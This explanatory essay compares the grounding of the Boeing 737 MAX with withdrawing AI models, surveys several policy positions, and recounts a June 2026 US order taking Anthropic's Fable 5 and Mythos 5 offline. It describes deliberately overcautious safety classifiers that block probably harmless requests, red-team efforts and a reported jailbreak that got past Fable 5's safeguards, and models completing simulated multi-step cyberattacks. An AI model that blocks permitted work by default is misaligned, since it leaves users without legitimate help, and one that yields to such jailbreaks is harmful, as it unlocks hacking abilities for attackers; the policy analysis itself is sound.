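# Grounding aircraft and withdrawing AI models: where the comparison fails and what still carries over

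## How an aircraft fleet is grounded and how an AI model is withdrawn

A grounding is an order that prohibits flights by any aircraft of a particular type, or by any that still need a check or repair. Aviation regulators issue one when an accident or defect suggests a design fault that may cause other aircraft of that type to fail in the same way. The best-known recent case is the Boeing 737 MAX, a passenger jet that regulators around the world grounded in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people.

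Some people who work on AI policy want governments to have the same power over AI models that they have over aircraft. They argue that if a model proves dangerous in one place, an authority should be able to take it out of use everywhere until its developer has corrected it. Something similar happened in June 2026, when a US government order took two of Anthropic's AI models offline. Sceptics say models differ too much from aircraft for the comparison to guide policy. Copying a model costs almost nothing, its provider can change it overnight, people use it for countless purposes, and its harms seldom arrive as a single visible disaster. To judge this objection, we need to understand why grounding works in aviation and what the nearest equivalent for a model would be.

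### Airworthiness directives

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually deals with a fault in a whole type of aircraft by issuing an airworthiness directive. This is a legally binding order that may require operators to inspect the aircraft, restrict its use, repair it or stop flying it. The legal basis is eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), part of the federal aviation regulations. Under Part 39, the FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product, which may be an aircraft, engine, propeller or piece of installed equipment. It must also find that other products of the same type design probably have the condition or will develop it. The type design is the approved design that all aircraft of one model share.

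The finding about other products turns a repair job into a matter for the whole fleet. A bracket cracked by a hard landing is a problem for that aircraft's owner. But if the bracket cracked because it was designed too thin, every aircraft built to that design has the same problem, and the FAA can act against all of them without inspecting each one.

Whoever operates the aircraft must then comply with the directive, and violates the rule each time they fly without doing so. The directive still applies if the owner has altered the part at issue, unless the FAA approves another way of complying. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* page, the manufacturer must report defects when it learns of them, design the correction, and build that correction into new aircraft.

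Most directives require much less than a grounding. In June 2019, the FAA announced one that gave operators ten days to find and remove certain slat tracks, which are rails on the front edge of the wing, because a supplier might have made them badly. The FAA follows a fairly settled process, which it described in its summary of the 737 MAX review (FAA, 2020). A report of a defect may come from any source. Specialists judge how urgent it is and, where they can, calculate the risk to the fleet and to a single aircraft. If the risk exceeds the agency's guidelines, the specialists work out how soon the defect must be corrected, and a board of experts reviews the proposed remedy. In an emergency, the FAA may skip steps.

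A grounding can be divided into five steps. The *finding* is the regulator's conclusion that something about the aircraft is, or may well be, unsafe. The regulator sets the *scope* by deciding which aircraft the finding covers. It issues an *order* that forbids flying them and specifies who must obey. The *correction* is a remedy that the manufacturer designs and the regulator approves. The *return to service* is the decision that the grounded aircraft may fly again once stated conditions are met. The steps can overlap, and for the 737 MAX the finding came in two parts, twenty months apart.

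### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first version of the MAX on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), and airlines began carrying passengers on it that May. Its engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat higher and farther forward. In rare situations, such as the approach to a stall, the engines made the control column feel lighter in the pilot's hands than the regulations allow. To address this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

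MCAS took its reading of that angle from a single sensor. On 29 October 2018 the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings because a repair shop had miscalibrated it, and MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots countered with the electric trim switch and then released it, the software reset itself and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea thirteen minutes after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died.

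The FAA first responded with an airworthiness directive that let the aircraft keep flying. It received an analysis of the flight recorder on 4 November, made a preliminary risk assessment the next day, and on 7 November issued the emergency directive, which required crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The FAA had noticed that the same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that the crew had switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely, so it inferred that an average crew could do the same. It regarded the directive as a stopgap and told Boeing to change the software.

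On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. Regulators differed in how much evidence they required before grounding the type. China's grounded it first, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing 737 MAX Fleet's Return To Service Gains Momentum*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended all MAX flights from 19:00 UTC on 12 March because nobody could yet rule out similar causes for this crash and Lion Air's (EASA, *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0051R1*, 2019). That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review so far "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" (FAA, 2021). The FAA grounded the MAX the next day. By then it had wreckage showing that the aircraft had been in a configuration in which MCAS could act, and better satellite data on the flight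 path, which resembled that of the Lion Air aircraft.

The United States was the last country to ground the 737 MAX, according to AVweb's *FAA Brass Overruled Engineers On MAX Grounding*. Citing an inspector general's review, the article reports that FAA engineers urged an immediate grounding and officials above them declined. A later AVweb article, *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, is less critical but compatible with the first. FAA officials told the inspector general that they had wanted more detailed data before deciding, and emails from those four days supported this. EASA and the FAA faced much the same uncertainty, but EASA grounded the aircraft because the crashes might have had a common cause, while the FAA waited for evidence that they did.

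The scope of the grounding was less open to dispute. Both crashed aircraft were 737-8s, but the FAA also grounded the 737-9 because the two versions share nearly all their design features. It did not ground the previous generation of 737s because they have no MCAS. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), a notice to foreign regulators, gives the worldwide fleet on 11 March as 387 aircraft with 59 operators, including 74 aircraft on the US register.

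The European order was an airworthiness directive, but the FAA issued the US order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), under a separate power to issue immediate orders in an emergency. The FAA did not have to know what was wrong with the aircraft to use that power; it cited similarities between the accidents and a possible shared cause that it still had to investigate. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights but not take off again. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate, and a pilot could lose a licence or pay up to $1,466 per flight. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The order bound US airlines everywhere and all operators inside US territory, so the worldwide grounding consisted of many national ones.

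On 1 April 2019 the FAA expected to receive Boeing's finished software correction within weeks, but it did not approve the new design until 17 November 2020. In the meantime, the review expanded from MCAS to the system around it, and the FAA listed seven safety issues. MCAS now compares two sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once per event, and its strength is limited so that pilots can hold the nose up with the control column alone. An alert that the two sensors disagree, which had worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, became standard.

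Some of the seven issues went beyond the causes of the two crashes. Engineers found an extremely unlikely computer failure that would have required the pilots to react quickly, so Boeing had each flight computer monitor the other. They also found wires that ran too close together. Boeing revised or added eight emergency checklists and proposed new training. More than 40 FAA staff worked on the review full time, and the agency made every compliance decision itself, although US law allows it to delegate some of them to Boeing.

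The repair itself required little work. The FAA estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which ordered the repair, that each aircraft would need one hour of labour to install the new flight control software, up to 79 hours to reroute the wires and 10 to test the sensors. Nearly all of the twenty months went into working out what to install and whether it was safe.

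On 18 November 2020, the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to return to service by signing both the directive and the rescission of its emergency order. In the directive, the FAA finally identified the unsafe condition, in which one false sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly while other alarms distracted the crew. The directive replaced the emergency order for the US fleet because, as the FAA (2020) explained in the rescission, no existing aircraft could fly until its operator had carried out the corrections. Each aircraft also had to make a test flight before any other flight. US airline pilots had to complete special training first, and the FAA had to approve each airline's training programme. FAA inspectors would review in person every aircraft that Boeing had built during the grounding, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Other countries made their own decisions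 about returning the aircraft to service.

Some members of the public had asked the FAA to ban the MAX permanently. The agency replied that the required changes addressed the unsafe condition, so it had no factual basis for a permanent grounding. As the reply shows, a grounding is a response to a danger rather than a penalty, and it lasts only as long as that danger does.

### What it means to withdraw a model

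A modern AI model is a file containing billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Copies of the same weights are identical, so a trained model fits the idea of a type design better than an aircraft does. The Lion Air crash resulted from both a flaw in the shared design and a bad sensor on one aircraft. Copies of a model do not develop individual faults through wear or careless repairs, though the instructions, tools and filters around them vary from one product to the next.

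Whether a developer can fully withdraw an AI model depends on who holds its weights. The weights of a served model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the main models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, stay with the provider or its cloud partners, and users reach the model only over a network. The provider can therefore cut off every user by refusing their requests. Developers of open-weight models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish the weights for anyone to download, copy and alter. They can later remove the files from their own sites, but people can keep running copies they have already downloaded.

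People speak loosely of "pulling" or "shutting down" a model, and the phrase can cover quite different measures:

- A restriction leaves the model in use but narrows what it will do. The provider might, for example, tighten a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it judges harmful.
- A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one, so that users keep a service but lose whatever the newer version added.
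- A withdrawal ends access to the model, either for everyone or for a group of users, by the provider's own choice or because an authority has ordered it.

The 737 MAX case has counterparts to restricting and withdrawing an AI model, but not to rolling one back. After the first crash, the FAA in effect restricted the aircraft, which kept flying under a changed procedure. The grounding order of March 2019 corresponds to a withdrawal. Boeing could not roll the aircraft back by deleting MCAS, because without it or something comparable the MAX would have failed the handling rules, and no airline can quickly turn a MAX back into the previous 737. Companies also withdraw AI models for commercial reasons, usually because a newer model has replaced them. A withdrawal closely resembles a grounding only if it responds to a danger and lasts until somebody has dealt with that danger.

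### When a difference defeats the comparison

Any two things differ in endless ways, so a list of differences between aircraft and AI models proves little by itself. Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) offers a way to sort such a list. Hesse sets out an analogy in two columns, such as sound and light. Each row pairs similar features, such as echoes with reflections or pitch with colour, and the features within each column are related to one another, chiefly by cause and effect. For Hesse, a similarity between the columns supports a conclusion only if one of these relations connects it to the feature being inferred. Differences that leave that connection intact do not weaken the inference. For example, sound needs air and light does not, but echoes still correspond to reflections because both result from how waves behave when they meet a surface.

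Paul Bartha made the demand stricter in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). Someone arguing from an analogy must first state the connection in the familiar case, then give some reason to think a connection of the same kind could hold in the new one. The critical differences, which block the argument, are the known ones that bear on that connection.

Hesse and Bartha wrote mainly about science and mathematics, where the connection is a cause or a proof. For a legal rule, the connection is the reason the rule works. The test is therefore that a difference defeats the transfer of a rule only if the rule works because of the property that differs. A sceptic has to name the step of a grounding that depends on the difference, and an advocate has to explain why that step succeeds in aviation. They may well disagree about the explanation, in which case the test will show where their dispute lies but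 will not settle it.

Unlike aircraft, models have no wings, but this difference has no bearing on whether an authority could order a model out of use, because no step of a grounding depends on wings. Part 39 applies in the same terms to engines and propellers, which have no wings either.

States register aircraft individually, and each aircraft has an operator whom the regulator can name. That is how the FAA knew within a day of the second crash that 74 of the aircraft were on its own register. It could therefore address its order to specific operators, who stood to lose a certificate, and require a sensor test and a flight for every aircraft before that aircraft returned to service. Nobody keeps such a register of the copies of an AI model. The finding would still hold without one, because inferring from one faulty product that all others of the same design are faulty doesn't require a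 list. The order and the return to service do rely on the register, and whether they fail without it depends on whether something else can replace it. The provider's control over access might do so for a served model, but there is no obvious substitute for an open-weight model that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

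## Four views on whether an AI model can be grounded

Most people who argue about grounding AI models accept that some models are dangerous or soon will be. They disagree about where the danger comes from, and therefore about what an authority would have to switch off. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX because it suspected a fault in a design that every aircraft of the type shared. Advocates of a similar power over AI think a model can have a fault in the same way. Others think the danger comes from how people use a model, from the company that builds it, or from a capability that several models share, in which case switching off one model achieves little.

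### Blocking or reversing a release

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI law should be modelled on agencies like the FAA. The essay appeared in June 2026, two days before the government order against Anthropic's own models. Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, would have to undergo technical tests and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that fell short of a high safety standard. Blocking a release corresponds to refusing to certify a new aircraft, and reversing one corresponds to a grounding.

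In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic asked for less regulation than it does now. It favoured transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. Amodei explains that nobody then knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a stricter law would probably have imposed useless duties and missed the real risks. He thinks there is now enough evidence to go further. The main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that, according to Anthropic's summary of its proposals, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei writes that biological risks may soon follow, and that risks from AI systems acting on their own may come not long after.

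This argument works only if testers can establish that a model is dangerous without knowing who will use it or for what, and if the possible harm is bad enough that waiting for it would be a mistake. Amodei makes both premises easier to defend by keeping the power narrow. It would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. A model that gave poor legal advice or treated job applicants unfairly would fall outside it. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

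The essay proposes mandatory third-party testing above a threshold of computing power but gives no figure. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), the legislative proposal that accompanied the essay, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, used to train a model. It covers developers that exceed this threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a test of capabilities might have to replace the computing threshold.

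Each developer would have to hire at least one independent evaluator to examine its models and publish a review of its risk report. A government agency could act if the developer had not produced the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator's review found that the models, as deployed with their safeguards, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The agency could seek fines, or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation. For models already in use, the framework allows the agency to require restrictions on usage and access "in extreme cases".

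That last remedy is the closest Anthropic comes to a grounding power, and the framework includes optional limits on it that the FAA does not face. One would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk and require a finding from the developer or the evaluator. Another would require the agency to sue and let a court decide the remedy, whereas the FAA grounded the MAX first and gave airlines 60 days to seek review. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency might impose a provisional remedy that would lapse unless a court upheld it. Lawmakers could combine these options, but Anthropic does not explain who would lift a restriction on a deployed model or on what evidence, decisions that took twenty months in the MAX case.

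The framework is also slower than aviation at the start. A developer would have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, whereas the FAA issued its emergency directive on the MAX nine days after the Lion Air crash.

Even so, Anthropic would give the government more power than OpenAI, its main American rival, would. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, could not block a deployment. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome. The rules would bind the company and its largest competitors but exempt small ones, and Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Because it already tests its models heavily, Anthropic might find such rules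 cheaper to follow than its rivals would. But the rules would also give the government a power over Anthropic's products that the company could have opposed, so it has commercial reasons both to support them and to resist them.

Amodei also suggests that the comparison may stop holding, perhaps relatively soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble weapons-usable nuclear material. They would then threaten humanity and call for stricter measures. He adds that severe biological risks might be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy aviation. Regulators grounded the MAX after its second crash, but waiting for a disaster before withdrawing an AI model would be of little use if people most fear the first disaster.

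### Dangerous uses of ordinary models

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that testers can find the danger in the model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a post in their newsletter (now called AI as Normal Technology), they argue that whether an AI output does harm usually depends on information the model does not have. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) featured the post in March of that year.

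Their clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures the recipient to a malicious web page or attachment. The email may contain only a reminder that a deadline is near and a request to open a link, and legitimate companies send emails like that every day. The fraudster need not show the model the malicious page, so a developer could prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all.

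Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in more alarming cases, such as bioweapons and disinformation. Information on how to create pathogens is already on the internet, they write, and the hard parts of a biological attack are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of the questions an attacker would ask are ordinary ones in synthetic biology, so making sure a model never helped would mean having it refuse all bioengineering requests. Disinformation doesn't require falsehoods. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had about 50 times the effect of false ones, so a propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries and then add the misleading context.

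They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly at the places where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also want regulators to judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could do without it. A provider that hosts a model can help by reviewing accounts after the fact, since hundreds of requests from one user reveal more about intent than a single request.

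If they are right, a regulator would often struggle to write the grounding order. The FAA could eventually state the MAX's unsafe condition in a sentence, and Boeing could remove that condition and still have an airliner. For a model that helps with phishing, the unsafe condition would be that it writes persuasive emails, which its customers pay for. The developer couldn't remove that ability without losing the product, so the regulator would have no clear point at which to lift the order.

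Narayanan and Kapoor apply the claim mainly to misuse, and think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias, and attacks that trick a model through its inputs. They make an exception for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children, and think it makes sense to build refusals for these into the model. They first listed sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented.

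Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, answered them in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agreed with many of their points but objected to the general rule. O'Keefe argued that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the surrounding system or use, that deciding which takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding either kind do not help.

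O'Keefe's modest position is enough to support the case for grounding. Aviation regulators need the power to ground aircraft because some accidents, though not all, come from a faulty design. An aircraft's safety also depends on the context in which it is flown. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, and the FAA later made pilot training a condition of flying the MAX again. The FAA could still ground the type because all MAX crews do roughly the same job in roughly the same conditions. The harder problem for AI is that models are used in widely varying contexts.

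The phishing argument also weakens as models do more of the work themselves. A model that drafts an email has only the email as context. If it carries out an entire attack, it handles the target, the malicious page and the stolen data, so it has much more of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would lack. In 2024 they urged testers to give early warning of models that could run a whole attack, from scanning a victim's social media to hiding the traces. Some models can now complete multi-step simulated attacks. Even then, a security tester hired to break into a company's network will make much the same requests as a criminal.

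### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, also doubt that it helps to call safety a property of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that the law should apply to the large companies that develop frontier AI, rather than to uses of models.

Part of their case is that it is hard to define which models a law covers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, but the amount of computing power used in training had become a poor guide to what a model could do. That month OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more computing power when a user asked a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly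 fell below the bill's threshold.

The computing used to train a model is also hard to count. Developers often restart failed training runs from an earlier point, and they use existing models to generate training data for new ones. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count either kind of computing, and different states might decide differently. A law could instead name dangerous behaviour, such as a strong tendency to deceive, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that experts still dispute how to recognise it. A law that applied only after a developer found such behaviour would also reward developers for not looking for it.

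Their most direct challenge to grounding is that the danger may not be in any one model. They imagine a developer that has a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with some. Each may be acceptable alone even if the pair is not, so a regulator that grounded either would be grounding a model with no defect of its own. Other dangers involve no model at all. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or a developer might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems.

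Regulating uses has the opposite problem, because there are too many of them. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected decisions in areas such as employment. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a small business might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. A user also has little chance of detecting a deceptive tendency that a model acquired in training.

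Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banking to explain why the company is the better target for regulation. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve drugs one by one. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, and their sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. An aircraft falls between their two examples, since its design stays fixed after delivery but its safety depends on years of maintenance. A served model is closer to the bank, because its provider can change the safeguards and tools around it on any day.

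None of this rules out an order to withdraw a model. The trigger decides which companies the law covers, but Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the law would then require of them, saying that mild and stringent requirements would both fit. Aviation already combines the two approaches, since the FAA certifies airlines as companies and also issues orders about particular types of aircraft. Anthropic's framework also combines them, with one threshold for the model and another for the company, and its spending figure is the same $1 billion. A proposal in Lawfare for a self-regulatory body of AI developers also uses a threshold based on the model. Until a better test is available, the body would admit any organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

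By June 2026, Ball was arguing against a practice that had already begun. The Trump administration had announced a voluntary testing programme for frontier models earlier that month. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball calls the result a licensing system in all but name, and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get a licence. Ball had already told the story as a parable in *Leviathan Waking* (2026), in which a country with no drug regulator indefinitely bans a valuable new drug after it puts a handful of patients in hospital. It is not clear whether the government wants a remedy for that side effect, an end to all side effects or an apology.

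Ball's economic objection applies to any long grounding. In the June essay, quoted by Willison (2026), Ball explains that developers recover much of the cost of training a frontier model in the first few months after its release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. Boeing could resume selling the MAX after twenty months because airlines still wanted it. A frontier model would be obsolete by then, so even a temporary order could destroy most of its commercial value. That gives developers a reason to fix a fault quickly, but also to hide it.

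Ball's remedy is to audit developers. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, Ball would turn the state laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks into a federal law. Private auditors would then check each company against its own framework, and the government would certify the auditors without conducting reviews itself. Ball has long been wary of giving officials a larger role. In an earlier essay, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball opposed safety standards for frontier models for the time being, mainly out of doubt that policymakers could design them.

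Readers raised two good objections in the comments on the June essay at Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter. If a company writes the standard that its auditors apply, it can pass by writing a weak one. Many harms will also appear only after release. Drug companies collect reports of side effects at that stage, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for AI. Ball also had a stake in the outcome by then, because *That Untravell'd World* (2026) had announced Ball's move to OpenAI, which such audits would cover. SmarterX notes that Ball presented the June essay as a personal view. Supervising companies has still gained support as an idea. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body like FINRA, through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

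### Capabilities that remain elsewhere

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, takes the danger seriously but thinks switching off a model does little to reduce it. Krikorian wrote *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* days after the June order used export controls to cut off access to the two Anthropic models. Krikorian argues that such controls work on something that exists in one place, but that the abilities that worried the government were spreading.

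The evidence is of two kinds. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had set up a simulated cyberattack with many steps, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. In the week of the order, the Chinese company Moonshot released a coding model under a permissive licence, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, released the weights of its GLM-5.2 a few days later. Krikorian admits that these releases do not prove that the Chinese models match Mythos. An export control can still create obstacles and gain time. Krikorian sees some value in that but does not regard it as safety.

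The figures support a narrower conclusion than the article draws. Each model had ten attempts, so a difference between two successes and three tells us very little about how they compare, and they may be equal or some way apart. The test also used Mythos Preview, while the order removed Fable 5 and Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5. Krikorian shows that rivals were close to Anthropic's earlier model, but doesn't show that an attacker who lost the newer ones could have replaced them that week.

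Krikorian's other objection is that a shutdown deprives defenders of a tool. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview and used it to fix 271 bugs in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of those flaws. More than 80 security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, made a similar complaint and called the shutdown reckless. Mozilla stood to lose a useful tool, and Krikorian also writes a newsletter about open-source AI.

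These two objections are in tension. If attackers can easily replace a withdrawn model, defenders can too, and they lose little. If the model is hard to replace, its withdrawal hinders attackers as well as defenders. Krikorian can hold both objections only if defenders lose more than attackers, which is possible because defenders obey the order and work openly with the provider, while attackers may use whatever they can find. But Krikorian also says the scarce resource is people to triage and repair flaws. With about 1,500 disclosed flaws still unpatched, a pause in finding more might have done defenders relatively little harm for a while.

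Aviation has no exact parallel to the deliberate misuse of a model, because nobody was trying to crash a 737 MAX. Passengers whom airlines moved to other aircraft escaped the faulty software, but a criminal who loses access to one model will look for another with the same dangerous ability. The availability of substitutes made the grounding of the MAX bearable, but it may make withdrawing a model ineffective when the danger is misuse. Substitutes would be less of a problem if the model itself had malfunctioned, because users who switched to a sound model would avoid the fault.

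Krikorian's argument about procedure does not depend on any of this. Krikorian writes, "The model was never the thing that needed governing. The switch was." Krikorian observes that developers and governments have built reviews and tests for turning models on but have written no rules for turning one off. A proper shutdown would need a published threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check on whether it was right. A commenter on the article made the useful point that the lack of rules would be a failure even if the model were dangerous.

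An advocate of grounding can accept all of these demands, since aviation regulators meet most of them by stating criteria in advance, giving written reasons and being subject to court review. Anthropic's framework would likewise restrict the agency to listed violations and allow expedited review. Krikorian and Amodei therefore want similar procedures, but they disagree about whether a shutdown under good rules would make anyone safer.

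### Where approval rules fit badly

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and Carson Ezell (2024) examined a related idea, approval regulation, under which frontier models would need a licence before release, as drugs do from the US Food and Drug Administration. The regulator sets minimum standards for experiments on a product and makes the licence depend at least partly on them. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a simple version would suit frontier AI poorly, and they name four areas of weak fit. They discuss permission to release a product, but each of the four areas also bears on a later order to withdraw it.

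An AI model is hard to define as a regulated product. The FAA could exclude the previous generation of 737s from its order because they had no MCAS. A regulator grounding an AI model would have to decide whether the order covered a slightly retrained version, a smaller model trained on the original's answers, or the same weights inside another company's product.

The harms of AI also involve what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can put reliable odds on the outcomes. At first, this is a bigger problem for an authority that licenses products than for one that grounds them. EASA, for example, did not need to know the odds of a third crash to suspend MAX flights. The uncertainty becomes a problem for the grounding authority later, when it must decide whether the product is safe enough to return to service.

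Carpenter and Ezell add that risks may be transmissible, so harm can spread beyond where it began. A grounded aircraft can do no further damage, but an order against a model would not recall a computer virus that somebody had already written with it. Finally, many organisations share in building and running an AI system. One may train the model, another host it and a third build an application on it, so the authority has to know which must obey the order and which must supply the correction.

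Carpenter and Ezell expect that better testing and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024) takes a similar position, though it favours approval regulation. It recommends that governments seriously consider such a regime, but that they take preparatory steps before applying one to frontier models.

### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes from four questions of fact. One is how much of the danger an order can remove. Amodei's proposal works best if the developer holds the only copies of a model and nobody else offers its equal. Anthropic acknowledges part of this difficulty in its framework, which insists on strict security because a model that is safe to deploy stops being safe if someone steals it. Krikorian thinks other developers are already releasing equivalent models.

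A grounding is most valuable when the repair takes a long time. The provider of a served model may be able to change it within hours, which could make a withdrawal unnecessary or very short. But if Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison with banks holds, a provider can introduce a new danger just as quickly. It also remains unclear who will check a fast repair.

A model's range of uses affects both whether a regulator can find it unsafe and what people lose if it is withdrawn. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a regulator can condemn a model for something that most of its users do innocently. Krikorian's example of Firefox shows what those users may lose. Amodei accepts that loss in a few areas where the possible harm is catastrophic, so somebody must be able to separate those areas from the rest.

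The remaining difference is how visible the harm is. Regulators knew where to look after two crashes less than five months apart. Amodei relies on tests and incident reports to identify a dangerous model before anything comparable happens, while Narayanan and Kapoor would monitor the places where people use a model's output. Both approaches can miss a harm that affects many people slightly and that none of them thinks to report.

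## The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because of a test result rather than an accident. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before explicitly intervened to limit the release of a frontier model, so this is the closest thing to a grounding that AI has had. Much of the story comes from unnamed officials or people close to Anthropic, and the two groups contradict each other on important points.

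### One model sold as two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safety classifiers that blocked requests connected with hacking.

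Anthropic deliberately made these classifiers overcautious, so they blocked ambiguous requests and many that were probably harmless along with the dangerous ones. The company calls this extra blocking a safety margin. A jailbreak might therefore unlock only harmless work inside the margin. It might instead unlock the abilities that made Mythos 5 too risky to sell openly, which would in effect give Mythos 5 to anyone who knew the technique. The two sides never agreed on which kind of jailbreak this one was.

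According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped the company attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find narrower ones. Anthropic's side has given two accounts of the government's role in the release. The company says the government explicitly approved it, as Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says only that officials knew the date and did not object.

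### From Amazon's report to the order

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. In the days after the release, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan, citing sources familiar with Amazon, report that Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models were a concern. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a different account from Politico, in which the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. At least five other companies also called officials.

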